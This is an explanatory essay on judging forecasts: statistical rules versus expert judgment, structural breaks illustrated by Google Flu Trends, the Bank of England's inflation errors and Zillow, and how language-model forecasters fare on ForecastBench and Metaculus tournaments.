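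That division of labour once settled a public dispute. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet with more power to stop an attacker, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Both sides hired ballistics experts and argued for particular bullets. Two researchers, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, instead had the policymakers name the effects they cared about and had the ballistics experts rate each bullet on those effects. Nobody could agree on weights, so the researchers made them equal. The winning bullet had more stopping power than the one in use and was less likely to injure people, and the city council adopted it. (Dawes notes that only eight bullets were worth considering, since every other one was worse than some rival all round, so any weighting would have picked one of the eight.)

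### When to trust a rule, and when to trust an expert

Kahneman had spent a career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. They expected to disagree with each other but mostly agreed.

In their view, an expert's intuition deserves trust when there are reliable clues and the expert has had a good chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some can recognize a dangerous infection before a blood test shows it, though they struggle to say how. People who pick stocks or forecast politics decades ahead have hardly any reliable clues to learn. The expert's confidence doesn't help tell these cases apart, since a wrong intuition feels the same as a right one.

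A fixed rule needs a trustworthy list of variables, an outcome that people can measure reliably, and a body of similar past cases. Enough must be at stake to justify the effort of building the rule, and changing conditions must be unlikely to make it obsolete. Someone also has to keep checking it against results. A rule that weights its variables equally can be built with fewer past cases, but without past cases nobody can tell whether it works.

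Rules and experts often predict equally well because they succeed under many of the same conditions. Rules do better when the clues are real but weak. Kahneman and Klein give the example of loan default. Few borrowers default, no single fact identifies those who will, and a loan officer can't learn the faint patterns from experience or apply them consistently across many applications. Rules also do better when outcomes are almost perfectly predictable and people make mistakes only when their attention lapses.

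Skill varies by task even within one profession. Auditors can be good with hard figures and poor at detecting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. The same could well be true of specialists in AI legislation. A specialist who has followed dozens of committee votes, and learned each result within days, may be good at forecasting the next one. But they get no feedback on whether a new law would prevent a catastrophe in 2035, so a good record on votes is little reason to trust their estimate of that law's effect.

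### The broken leg

Meehl also supplied the main argument for overriding a rule. Suppose a formula based on a professor's habits gives a 90% chance that the professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula has no variable for broken legs, because they are too rare to have appeared in its data, so any sensible person would ignore its prediction.

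In many of the samples that Kuncel and colleagues analyzed, experts predicted less accurately than a formula even though they had more information about the applicants. This is evidence against a claim often made by experts who resist formulas, that their cases are full of "broken legs", or unusual and decisive facts that the formula leaves out. If that were so, experts who had extra information and were free to use it should have beaten the formula. Kuncel and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that experts' judgments added little or nothing to the best formula based on the same clues.

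In Goldberg's experiment, models of psychologists predicted better than the psychologists themselves. Each model applied one psychologist's usual weighting to every case, removing departures due to insight as well as those due to error. The errors must therefore have reduced accuracy more than the insights improved it. The test was narrow, though, because the psychologists had only 11 scores to work from and were unlikely to find among them the kind of unusual fact, such as a broken leg, that justifies overriding a rule.

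The trouble is that people see too many broken legs. Imagine 100 cases in which a yes-or-no formula is right 80% of the time, except for one real broken leg where it is certain to be wrong. Left alone, it gets about 79 right. An expert who overrides it only for the real broken leg gets 80. An expert who overrides it in 20 cases, the real one and 19 others that merely felt special, gets about 69, because each mistaken override reverses a prediction that was probably correct. (These figures assume that the 19 hunches carry no information. Hunches with some truth in them would do less harm.)

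The broken leg is convincing because it is easy to verify and nearly settles the outcome by itself. A senator's apparent unease at a hearing is hard to verify and settles little. The resignation of the bill's sponsor is easy to verify, but it is much less decisive than a broken leg.

People also reject formulas for making mistakes that look stupid. No clinician is known to have beaten Goldberg's formula for diagnosing psychosis, but Dawes saw a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor try it and then drop it because it made obvious errors. The errors were probably real, but the hospital went back to clinicians, who made more errors that were harder to notice.

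### Outcomes that nobody predicts well

A rule can predict better than an expert and still be inaccurate. A dean once told Dawes that a formula was useless because its predictions correlated only 0.4 with students' later ratings, even though the admissions committee's correlated only 0.2: "Twice nothing is nothing." The square of a correlation is the share of variation explained, so the formula explained 16% of the variation in ratings and the committee explained 4%. Dawes replied that 16% was better than 4%, and asked why anyone assumed that the other 84% was predictable at all.

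The Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, tested that assumption with far more data. The organisers gave 160 research teams thousands of variables on each of more than 4,000 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship, and many used modern machine learning. The best entries explained only about 20% of the variation in grades and hardship and about 5% in the other four outcomes. A simple benchmark with four variables chosen by someone who knew the field did almost as well.

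The organisers did not have social workers make forecasts alongside the teams, so the challenge can't show which group predicts better. It does show that a lot of data and skill may add very little. The 20% is about what the formulas for job performance achieved, since 0.44 squared is 0.19. Whether that counts as a success depends on how often the signal is used. An employer choosing 10 people from 100 gains a lot from a weak signal, but a government making a single decision gains much less and should expect an honest forecaster to stay near the base rate.

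### Objections from the experts

Clinicians have long complained that these studies deny them their usual information. A psychologist who normally talks to patients for an hour is at a disadvantage when given only 11 numbers. The complaint is fair for Goldberg's study and others like it, and Dawes limits his claim accordingly. He found no study in which experts beat the statistics "when both are based on the same codable input variables". The complaint is much weaker for the hiring studies, where assessors often interviewed the candidates or watched them at work. Still, the finding may not hold when the expert has important information that can't be put into a formula.

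Another complaint is that researchers choose outcomes that are easy to score, such as first-year grades, rather than success over a whole career. Dawes accepts that the results could differ for distant and important outcomes but sees no reason why they would. The distant future is harder for everyone to predict, so experts would do better than formulas only if the formulas' accuracy fell faster than their own. Dawes adds that critics had had 25 years to produce an example and had failed. His reply works well for graduate students, whose prospects depend on much the same things from one decade to the next. It is less convincing for AI, where a formula might well lose accuracy faster than a person who notices that the world has changed. Kuncel and colleagues answer that a formula keeps most of its predictive power unless a variable's relationship with the outcome reverses, which they say researchers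 have never observed in hiring.

Few individual experts in these studies beat simple rules. In Goldberg's study, 5 of the 29 psychologists beat equal weights, but none beat the fitted formula. The best result for experts came from a study of 43 bank loan officers, who had to identify which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They were right 74% of the time, against 72% for models of their own judgment, though Goldberg later reversed this small advantage by rescaling the data. The ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities alone gave the right answer 80% of the time, and only nine of the officers did better.

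A more basic objection is that statistics about a group don't apply to an individual. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in the 1940s that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of reoffending. People make the same point about AI when they call a situation unprecedented. The logic is correct, but a decision-maker still needs an estimate, and the uniqueness of a case is no evidence that an expert's estimate is better than the statistical one. The objection is stronger when nobody can say which group the case belongs to.

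Nearly all these studies measure success by correlation, which shows how well a method ranks cases. Dawes defends this by arguing that most choices are comparative, as when a university wants the best 50 applicants. But choices in AI policy often depend on whether a risk is above a fixed threshold, such as 6%. A rule that doubled every probability would have the same correlation but get many of those decisions wrong. The old research therefore provides little evidence about calibration, which anyone using a decision threshold needs.

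### Does a language-model forecaster count as a rule?

Kuncel and colleagues call a method mechanical if it applies the same formula to every case, and holistic if it relies on judgment, insight or intuition. By this definition, a language-model forecaster is much more like the psychologist than the formula. It uses whatever its searches return rather than a fixed list of variables, and it may weight a poll heavily in one forecast and barely at all in the next. It also reaches different conclusions from one run to the next, as it did about the WorldAtlas map.

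An engineer could remove the disagreement between runs by switching off the model's random sampling and storing the search results. The same inputs would then always give the same output, which meets the literal definition of mechanical prediction. But the formulas also benefited from another kind of consistency, since Goldberg's gave each test score the same weight for every patient. A repeatable language model can still weigh the same kind of evidence differently from one question to the next, perhaps because of how a journalist phrased a headline, and rerunning it on the same question will reproduce the mistake.

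If anything, the 136 studies are a reason to be suspicious of language-model forecasters rather than evidence that they beat experts, because predictions tended to be less accurate when something other than a formula combined the information. The little direct evidence on language models is mixed. Murphy's system did worse when a formula computed its updates, which is roughly the method Dawes would have recommended. Alur and colleagues' supervisor model fits the older pattern better, since it beat a plain average only after they limited its overrides, much as a broken-leg rule would.

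Of the older arguments for fixed rules, the case for averaging applies best to language models. In the job-performance example, the inconsistent expert achieved a correlation of 0.31, but applying the same weights consistently would have given 0.45. Asking the expert five times wouldn't help much, because people remember their previous answers, whereas a language model can start afresh each time. If its lapses were as large as the expert's and independent between runs, averaging five runs would give a correlation of about 0.41, nearly as good as the equal-weights formula. Real runs share a model and often the same articles, so the gain is smaller, and averaging can't remove a mistake that every run makes. A language model also doesn't tire over hundreds of questions.

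A language-model forecaster that searches the news can find a decisive fact that no formula has a variable for, though averaging may then dilute its effect, as happened on the WorldAtlas question. Vivid but irrelevant details may also sway its forecast as easily as they sway an interviewer's judgment. A buyer can test for this by adding such a detail to a question, or rewording the question without changing its meaning, and checking whether the forecast changes.

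A formula also stays the same over time. Goldberg's 1965 formula for psychosis would give the same answers today, so its track record still applies. When a company replaces the model inside a language-model forecaster, or the search engine it uses returns different results, the old record is evidence about a related but different system. The new version may well be better. But a body that has made the forecaster's number a default should know which version produced the record, and should rerun a fixed set of questions whenever the version changes.

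Seniority and confidence are still poor reasons to prefer a person's forecast to a language model's, at least where feedback is slow and the clues are weak. The case for fixed rules also still holds, so a language model needs to be compared with them as well as with experts. Before paying for a forecaster, the agency deciding whether to hire 20 specialists could spend an afternoon working out how often bills that had reached the same stage became law, then adjusting that figure up or down by a set amount for two or three factors, such as support from both parties. If a language-model forecaster can't beat that rule on past bills, the agency has no reason to prefer it on this one, even if it beats human experts.

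## Checking whether past patterns still hold

The agency's rule based on past bills will work only if Congress still treats AI bills roughly as it did when those bills came up. Experts and language models also rely on the past, though less visibly. Economists call a change in the process that produces outcomes a regime change or structural break. After such a change, a forecaster with an excellent record can be wrong repeatedly in the same direction.

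When past patterns stop holding, a model usually does worse on new data than on the data used to build it. *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory* (2024) calls this a forecast breakdown. The remedy depends on what has changed, but a drop in accuracy doesn't show what that is.

### What can change

Sometimes the old relationships still hold, but the forecaster meets new kinds of cases. Suppose the agency built its rule from bills that fund AI research, and now has to forecast a bill that makes AI companies liable for harm. Funding bills may pass as often as ever, but a liability bill has richer opponents, so the record of funding bills is little help in forecasting it. The agency then needs to find cases more like the new one, or admit that there aren't any.

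In other cases the relationship between signs and outcomes changes. Many American hospitals use a model from the software company Epic that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Fever used to be a useful sign of bacterial sepsis. Then the wards filled with patients whose fevers came from Covid, and in April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the alerts because too many were false. Changes can also be gradual or recurring, and *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure* (2018) allows for both. It also allows for cases where the relationship stays the same but the outcome becomes more variable, so the old signs explain a smaller share of the variation.

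People may also change their behaviour because of a policy. This argument is called the Lucas critique, after the economist Robert Lucas, who made it in 1976. For example, past data might show that unemployment is low when inflation is high, which could tempt a government to let inflation rise to create jobs. But that pattern holds only while people don't expect the policy. Once workers and firms expect higher prices, they build them into wages, and the extra jobs disappear.

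The same thing could easily happen with AI. If companies train 12 models a year using more than a certain amount of computing power, and a new law imposes costly duties on every model above that line, some companies will train just below it instead. A forecaster who extrapolates will expect the law to cover about 12 models a year, which will be too high.

David Hendry and John Muellbauer, in the Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting*, argue that testing whether a policy model's equations held through earlier policy changes is crucial and fairly easy. It is fairly easy for interest rates, because central banks have changed them many times. It is much harder for the first law of its kind. The best available substitute is to look at how companies responded to similar thresholds in other industries.

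### A jump in the average

An invented example shows how a break in a pattern can make a bad forecasting rule better than a good one. A series of numbers has a mean of 10 and a variance of 4, and each value is independent of the last. A rule that always forecasts 10 has an expected squared error of 4, the lowest possible. A rule that repeats the last value has an expected squared error of 8, because the forecast and the outcome each vary around the mean with a variance of 4.

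Then the mean jumps to 16. The rule that forecasts the old mean is now 6 too low on average, so its expected squared error rises to

$$4 + (16-10)^2 = 40.$$

The rule that repeats the last value does slightly worse than that in the first period, with an error of 44, because the last value comes from before the jump. Its error returns to 8 from the second period on. The table also includes a compromise that forecasts the average of the last four values.

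| Rule | Before the jump | 1st period after | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old mean | 4 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Last value | 8 | 44 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Average of last four | 5 | 41 | 25.25 | 14 | 7.25 | 5 |

No rule predicts the jump, but the rules differ in how quickly they recover and in how much error they have in calm times. Suppose someone notices the problem and corrects the old mean after four bad periods. Repeating the last value then lowers the error by 32 in three of those periods and raises it by 4 in all other periods, so it is the better rule only if jumps come more often than about once every 27 periods. We can't choose between the rules using a record from calm times, because it contains no jumps.

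Michael Clements and David Hendry showed in the late 1990s that many standard economic models have the same weakness as the old-mean rule. The models assume that the economy will return to an earlier equilibrium, so they forecast badly when the equilibrium moves. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, notes that several ways of making these models more robust reduce them to naive rules, whose forecasts are often hard to beat. The drawback is extra variance in the errors, like the difference between 4 and 8 in the table.

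Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) explain in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* that shifts in the mean cause forecast failure, whereas a badly specified model rarely does so by itself. A model that leaves out a useful variable makes larger errors than it should, but its track record already reflects them. Errors caused by a shift in the mean can't be predicted from the track record.

A common fix is to add a recent error to the next forecast, which *Seeing into the Future* describes as putting the forecast "back on track". If the first value after the jump is 17, the old-mean rule's forecast of 10 was 7 too low, so its next forecast becomes 10 + 7, or 17. Here the fix gives the same forecast as repeating the last value, and it has the same drawback in calm times.

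*SynForecast* (2026) ran a more realistic version of this test. It generated sets of 300 artificial monthly series, added a jump of three standard deviations to each (the same relative size as the jump from 10 to 16), and compared forecasts with and without the jump. A rule that repeated the value from the same month a year earlier was unaffected unless the jump fell within the last year. A neural network that used only the last 18 months did badly when the jump fell inside that window. The method that fitted the whole history handled a jump six months back far better than the others. So it can be reasonable to use old data, provided the method can still adjust quickly to new data.

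A jump like this might not show up in the older research on experts and formulas, which mostly measured correlation. If every applicant's job performance improves by the same amount, a hiring formula still ranks them just as well, but all its predictions are now too low.

### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google began estimating the level of flu in the US from people's searches. It aimed to match the official figures on doctor visits for flu-like illness, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published about two weeks late. Engineers tested 50 million search terms to find those that best fitted 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some terms fitted by accident or because they were popular in winter, and the engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball by hand.

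*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) calls the first version of Google Flu Trends "part flu detector, part winter detector". It missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which was a new kind of case because it came out of season. Google revised the model that year, but from August 2011 its estimates were too high in 100 out of 108 weeks. During the 2012–13 season, they reached more than double the official figure.

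Google had probably caused much of the new problem itself. In June 2011 it reported that it had started suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could have led more people to search for flu even if no more of them were ill. Google had built the model on the assumption that a given volume of searches always meant the same amount of flu.

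Google announced changes to the model in October 2013, more than two years after the run of overestimates began. "Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick", by Lazer and colleagues, found that problems persisted the following season, and Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. Each week's error helped to predict the next week's, so Google could have used recent errors to correct the estimates throughout. A simple projection from old CDC reports had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, against 0.49 for Google's model. Combining the two and correcting for recent errors reduced the average to 0.23. The searches contained information about flu, but the model needed regular correction against the official data.

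### The Bank of England and inflation

In August 2021 the Bank of England forecast that UK inflation would peak at 4.0% at the end of that year and return to about 2% by the end of 2023. Instead, inflation reached 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 percentage points above the forecast for that quarter. According to the Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), inflation did not come back close to the August 2021 path until mid-2024.

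Much of this was bad luck. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the Bank's staff estimate that energy prices account for about half of the peak error. Other global factors explain most of the rest. But these shocks don't fully explain why inflation then stayed high. The Bank's two- and three-year forecasts were repeatedly too low after 2022, apparently because higher prices raised wages more than the Bank expected, and perhaps because firms and workers had changed how they set prices and pay.

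The Bank commissioned a review from Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, found a habit that could have slowed the Bank's recovery. Staff made each forecast by slightly adjusting the previous one, and they used their own judgment to patch over problems in the models. This is sensible in most quarters, but after a structural change, each patch makes the old model look a little more acceptable and delays its replacement.

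Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, argue that the Bank could have done better at the time. They show that its short-term forecasts, which were too low several times in a row by growing amounts, gave it enough information to estimate a new trend and make much better forecasts. They were working with hindsight and promoting their own method, so the size of the gain is uncertain. They also don't claim to have foreseen the break. Castle told INET Oxford, in *Bank of England mis-forecasts spur development of new methods*, that their forecasts are very accurate "other than immediately after each unmodelled shift". The last-value rule in the table behaves the same way.

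### Zillow's houses

Zillow, the American property website, began buying houses in 2018 to renovate and resell within months. To make a profit, it had to forecast each house's resale price. House prices rose unusually fast during the pandemic. When the rise slowed in the summer of 2021, Zillow was buying more houses than ever. It bought nearly 10,000 in the third quarter and sold about 3,000.

In October 2021, Zillow stopped signing new contracts to buy houses, blaming a backlog of renovations. In November it announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It had paid more for many houses than it now expected to sell them for, and it wrote down their value by $304 million for the third quarter alone. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said the company's price forecasts had been wrong in both directions by much more than it had thought possible.

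Zillow recognised the problem within months, much sooner than Google had, but by then it owned the houses. An organisation has to correct forecasting errors as fast as its decisions commit money. Sellers were also more likely to accept an offer that was too high than one that was too low, so Zillow would have lost money on the accepted offers even if its errors had averaged zero across all offers.

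### Whether people notice sooner

Experts missed the rise in inflation too, although failures like these seem to be a reason to prefer experts, who can see that the world has changed. Bernanke compared the Bank's forecasts with the average of a large panel of outside forecasters. This table shows the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) for inflation one year ahead, in percentage points.

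| Forecaster | 2015–19 | Mid-2021 to autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| Outside forecasters | 0.62 | 4.67 |
| European Central Bank (euro area) | 0.67 | 4.99 |
| Sweden's central bank (Swedish inflation) | 0.38 | 5.01 |

The Bank and the outside forecasters made much the same errors (the correlation was 0.97), so asking more experts would have provided almost no protection. Sweden's central bank had the best record of the four before the break and the worst after it.

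Statistical models did no better. The Bank compared its forecasts over 2015–25 with those from a model that predicts inflation only from recent inflation. The model's typical error was about 20% larger than the Bank's one year ahead and about the same two and three years ahead. The model's data began in 1997, so it had no examples of double-digit inflation to learn from.

Experts did have a large advantage when the change was obvious. During the pandemic, the Bank's staff knew that the government had closed shops and restaurants, and could allow for it before official statistics showed the effect. An event like a lockdown justifies overriding a formula. Over the decade, statistical models had errors about three times as large as the Bank's when estimating current-quarter economic growth, largely because of the pandemic.

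Yet the same staff did worse than a simple statistical model on unemployment, partly because by convention their forecasts assumed only the government policies already announced. In February 2021 most people expected the government to extend its furlough scheme, which paid the wages of workers with nothing to do. The Bank's staff probably expected this too, but their forecast assumed no extension. The government extended the scheme shortly afterwards.

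A useful way to compare people with language models is by how quickly each notices a change and how quickly each adjusts to it. People have an advantage when a change is visible, has a date, and clearly affects the outcome, but they seem to have none when the change is gradual and accepting it means giving up a theory they have used for years. In Hendry and Muellbauer's example, the UK's official budget forecaster overpredicted productivity growth for about a decade because its forecasts kept returning to the old average. A more robust version of the same kind of model would have cut the typical error by 75%.

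### Language models and ageing training data

A language model is trained on text collected up to a date called its knowledge cutoff, and has information about later events only if a search retrieves it. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, tested how much this matters with a benchmark called Daily Oracle. They used a language model to write 31,510 questions from daily news covering 2020 to 2024, such as which streaming service would carry a certain film, and had a range of models answer without searching. The figures below are the percentages of correct answers to multiple-choice questions with four options, where guessing would get 25%.

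| Model | Knowledge cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 77 | 78 | 74 | 69 | 62 |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 71 | 71 | 67 | 56 | 52 |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 50 | 50 | 44 | 41 | 43 |

Across all the models, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 58% to 52% over the period. On true-or-false questions it fell from 65% to 51%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

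These falls overstate the loss of forecasting ability. A question about 2020 may test only memory, because the answer could be in the model's training data. Only questions from after the cutoff test forecasting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost about five points in 2023, even though its training data could have included the answers. Dai and colleagues suggest that training data contain less text about recent months. They also counted refusals as wrong answers, which pulled some models below 50% on the true-or-false questions. GPT-3.5 did slightly better in 2024 than in 2023, so accuracy doesn't fall steadily after the cutoff. The clearest evidence that accuracy falls faster after the cutoff is GPT-4's decline on multiple-choice questions, which averaged 4% a year before its cutoff and 19% a year after it.

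Giving models news articles partly offset the decline in accuracy. When Dai and colleagues supplied five articles per question, accuracy generally improved as the articles became more recent, but it was still lower on questions from later years. One small model, Llama 3 8B, sometimes did worse with articles from before its cutoff than with none. Even when given the article that contained the answer, most models did somewhat worse on later questions, although accuracy could reach about 90%. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models had trouble using new facts because what they had learned about the world was out of date.

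The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the search was crude, a single keyword lookup with each article cut to 512 words. Systems that run several searches and follow up what they find should do better. But search is better at finding new events than at showing that a base rate has changed, because headlines don't report such changes. A model that has read thousands of articles about bills dying in committee may start with a low probability that an AI bill will pass and treat each new sign of support as a small exception, much as the Bank's staff adjusted each forecast from the previous one. Base rates about AI go out of date especially fast, and forecasters have tended to underestimate its progress.

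### Checks a user can run

The simplest check is to compare a forecaster's recent errors with its older ones, including their direction. In the example where the mean jumps from 10 to 16, suppose the user of the old-mean rule investigates whenever two forecasts in a row miss by more than 4 in the same direction. If the values follow a normal distribution, about one pair of periods in a thousand will trigger a false alarm when nothing has changed. After the jump, the first two periods have a 71% chance of triggering an investigation. The user therefore keeps the low error of 4 while the mean is stable and still has a good chance of recovering quickly when it changes.

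A yes-or-no forecast contains little information, so detecting a change takes many of them. Suppose a forecaster gave 10% to each of 40 events last year, and four happened. This year it gave 10% to another 40, and nine happened. If 10% were still right and the events were unrelated, nine or more would happen only about 1.5% of the time, so this result is a good reason to look for a change. The evidence is weaker if the events are related, because one surprise could cause several of them. For example, a scandal at an AI company could lead legislators to pass several bills.

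A forecaster's errors can also grow because the questions have become harder. Comparing them with the errors of a simple rule on the same questions helps show whether this is the cause. The Bank of England made this kind of comparison using statistical models. But the comparison can miss a change that makes every forecaster less accurate. The Bank's inflation errors matched those of outside forecasters throughout, even as both grew about sevenfold, so users need to check the absolute errors as well.

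A forecast for a year from now can't be scored for a year, so the agency should also ask for some short-term forecasts on the same subject, such as whether a committee will vote this month. If those start to come out consistently too high or too low, the longer forecast is probably suspect too.

Another check is to calculate the base rate from rival reference periods. Suppose that 3 of 60 comparable bills became law in earlier years, or 5%, but 3 of the last 10 did, or 30%. (These numbers are invented.) The agency's threshold for hiring was 25%, so the choice of period decides the matter. If $w$ is the probability that the recent rate now applies, the chance of the bill becoming law is

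$$0.30\,w + 0.05\,(1-w),$$

which is above 25% only if $w$ is more than 80%. Luck alone is a poor explanation for the recent bills, since an unchanged 5% rate would produce three or more successes in ten only about 1% of the time. But the agency should be careful if it picked those ten because they looked unusual. If both periods had given rates below 25%, it could have stopped there.

The rival period can be an older one. Hendry and Muellbauer report that the Bank of England, when challenged to test its model on the 1970s, dismissed the decade as irrelevant, although it also combined a war, an energy crisis and high inflation. The 1970s would have been a poor template in some ways, because energy's role in the UK economy was about 50% larger in 1973. Hendry and Muellbauer's own model, which draws on more than a century of data, captures the 2022 inflation surge well but overpredicts inflation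 in 2023. An old period can still show what is possible, even when its exact numbers no longer apply.

The user can ask a language-model forecaster which period its base rate comes from, then rerun the question with a rate from a different period in the prompt. If the forecast barely changes, the model may be failing to use the new information, or there may be good reasons for the small change, which the user can ask it to list. The user can also check the model's knowledge cutoff and describe any important later changes in the question, rather than relying on a search to find them.

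Finally, the user can name in advance an event that would void the forecast. The agency's 30% estimate might assume that the president remains opposed to regulation. The agency could write down that if the president publicly endorses the bill, the estimate is void and a named official must request a new one within two days. In August 2021 the Bank of England could have attached a similar condition to its assumption about gas prices, which turned out to be 77% below the actual price a year later. Naming the event in advance, like setting a threshold in advance, also makes it harder to discard a forecast just because it is unwelcome.

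## Checking the track record of language-model forecasters

Language-model forecasters have competed in two large public tests, *ForecastBench* and FutureEval, and by the end of 2026 the best of them performed about as well as top human forecasters on both. These results are evidence of skill, but how much a buyer can infer from them about a particular system depends on what the human forecasters did, what information the systems had, and how many questions there were.

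### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs *ForecastBench* in rounds of 500 questions. Half are market questions from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and half are dataset questions, which software generates from templates and data series. Forecasters submit their probabilities before anyone knows the outcomes, so no system can have memorised the answers. On the main leaderboard, teams may use any search tools and any mixture of models. A new system appears there only after 50 days, because early scores fluctuate.

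The comparison includes much less data from humans than from AI systems. The 39 superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and today's AI systems have answered different questions, so the institute adjusts each score for the difficulty of the questions answered.

In April 2026, the superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index (higher is better), according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction,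 41% of the time. The p-values for two systems from xAI and one from Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

A high p-value means the data can't distinguish between two forecasters, which is weaker than showing they are equally accurate. A test with few enough questions would fail to distinguish a superforecaster from a beginner.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute takes these more seriously than dataset questions, where language models have an advantage because they can look up a lot of data quickly. On a preliminary leaderboard for dataset questions alone, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

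The institute cautioned that the extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable as time passes, that scores may shift as more questions resolve, and that the margins of error overlap so much that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It promised a new round of superforecaster predictions for fall 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

### FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup

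Metaculus has collected new human forecasts for each comparison in FutureEval, its series of tournaments for forecasting bots. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It then formed a team from the ten bots that had done best on the questions only bots answered. This selection was fair because luck on the shared questions couldn't help a bot get onto the team.

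The score works like Metaculus's peer score, but compares two teams. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The table combines seasonal results from Metaculus with the latest results, from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last interval in the table is estimated from the reported p-value of 0.935.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% interval |
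|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

On a yes-or-no question, the bots would score −20 by giving 49% to an outcome that the Pros gave 60%. They would score −1.25 by giving it 59.3%, and −0.26 by giving it 59.8%. The improvement over the year to spring 2026 is far too large to be luck. We can't conclude anything from the change between spring and summer, because the summer result is less precise.

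Nobody can buy the bot team, however, and in spring the top bot on its own scored −4.51 against the Pros. Nine of the ten Pros individually outscored every bot that season, but by summer only four of the ten did, as Wilson reports. Adding more bots didn't help, since a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08. Averaging several runs of a good system is useful, but including many poor systems in the average loses most of the good system's skill.

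The Metaculus Cup is an open contest in which people and AI systems compete on the same questions, about fifty a season. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI came third. An AI won the summer Cup. The standings on August 20, before the final results, give an idea of the margin: a bot called laertes had 661 points, the best human had 621, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports these standings and withdraws an earlier judgment that language models couldn't compete with the best people. (De Neufville works with Preseen, the company whose system came third in spring.)

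Placings in open contests are easy to misread because most entrants answer only a few questions. In the spring Cup, one of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd among 1,130 people, which puts it in the top 3%. But among the people who answered more than three quarters of the questions, Metaculus ranks the same bot 33rd of 54, in the bottom half.

A contest's winner may also not be its best forecaster. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that when many questions depend on one event, a contestant can gamble on that event. Suppose that each of 40 policies has an 80% chance of going ahead if one party wins an election and a 20% chance if the other does, and the election is a toss-up. An honest forecaster gives every policy 50% and gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). A gambler bets on the first party and gives every policy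 80%. The gambler's expected score is 0.16 if that guess is right and 0.52 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.34. The gambler is the worse forecaster but has an even chance of finishing ahead. With hundreds of entrants, some gamblers will guess right. One human contest winner admitted choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning. Paleka and colleagues don't know whether language models do anything similar, but a buyer can guard against it by asking for results from several separate periods.

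### Comparing scores with the market price

*ForecastBench* shows forecasters a market price with each market question. That price is from the day the institute built the question set, ten days before forecasts are due. A score on these questions is impressive only if it beats the score a forecaster would get by copying that price.

A pseudonymous analyst, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out that figure from the benchmark's public code and data. The published score on market questions is

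$$100\left(1-\sqrt{C+d}\right),$$

where $C$ is the market's average Brier score over all the questions (0.0769 in August 2026) and $d$ is the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's on the questions the forecaster answered. The superforecasters had a $d$ of −0.0173, which gives 75.6. Cassi's was −0.0220, which gives 76.6. The benchmark measures $d$ against the price on the day forecasts are due, so someone who copied the ten-day-old price would have a $d$ of about +0.0076 and score 70.9. The superforecasters and Cassi therefore added roughly five points to what they were given.

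Scores from different months can't be compared, because $C$ in the formula changes as new questions resolve. Between April and August, $C$ rose by 37%, and the superforecasters' published score fell from 80.3 to 75.6 even though none of their forecasts changed. Comparing Cassi's 76.6 in August with the superforecasters' 80.3 in April would wrongly suggest that the superforecasters were still ahead.

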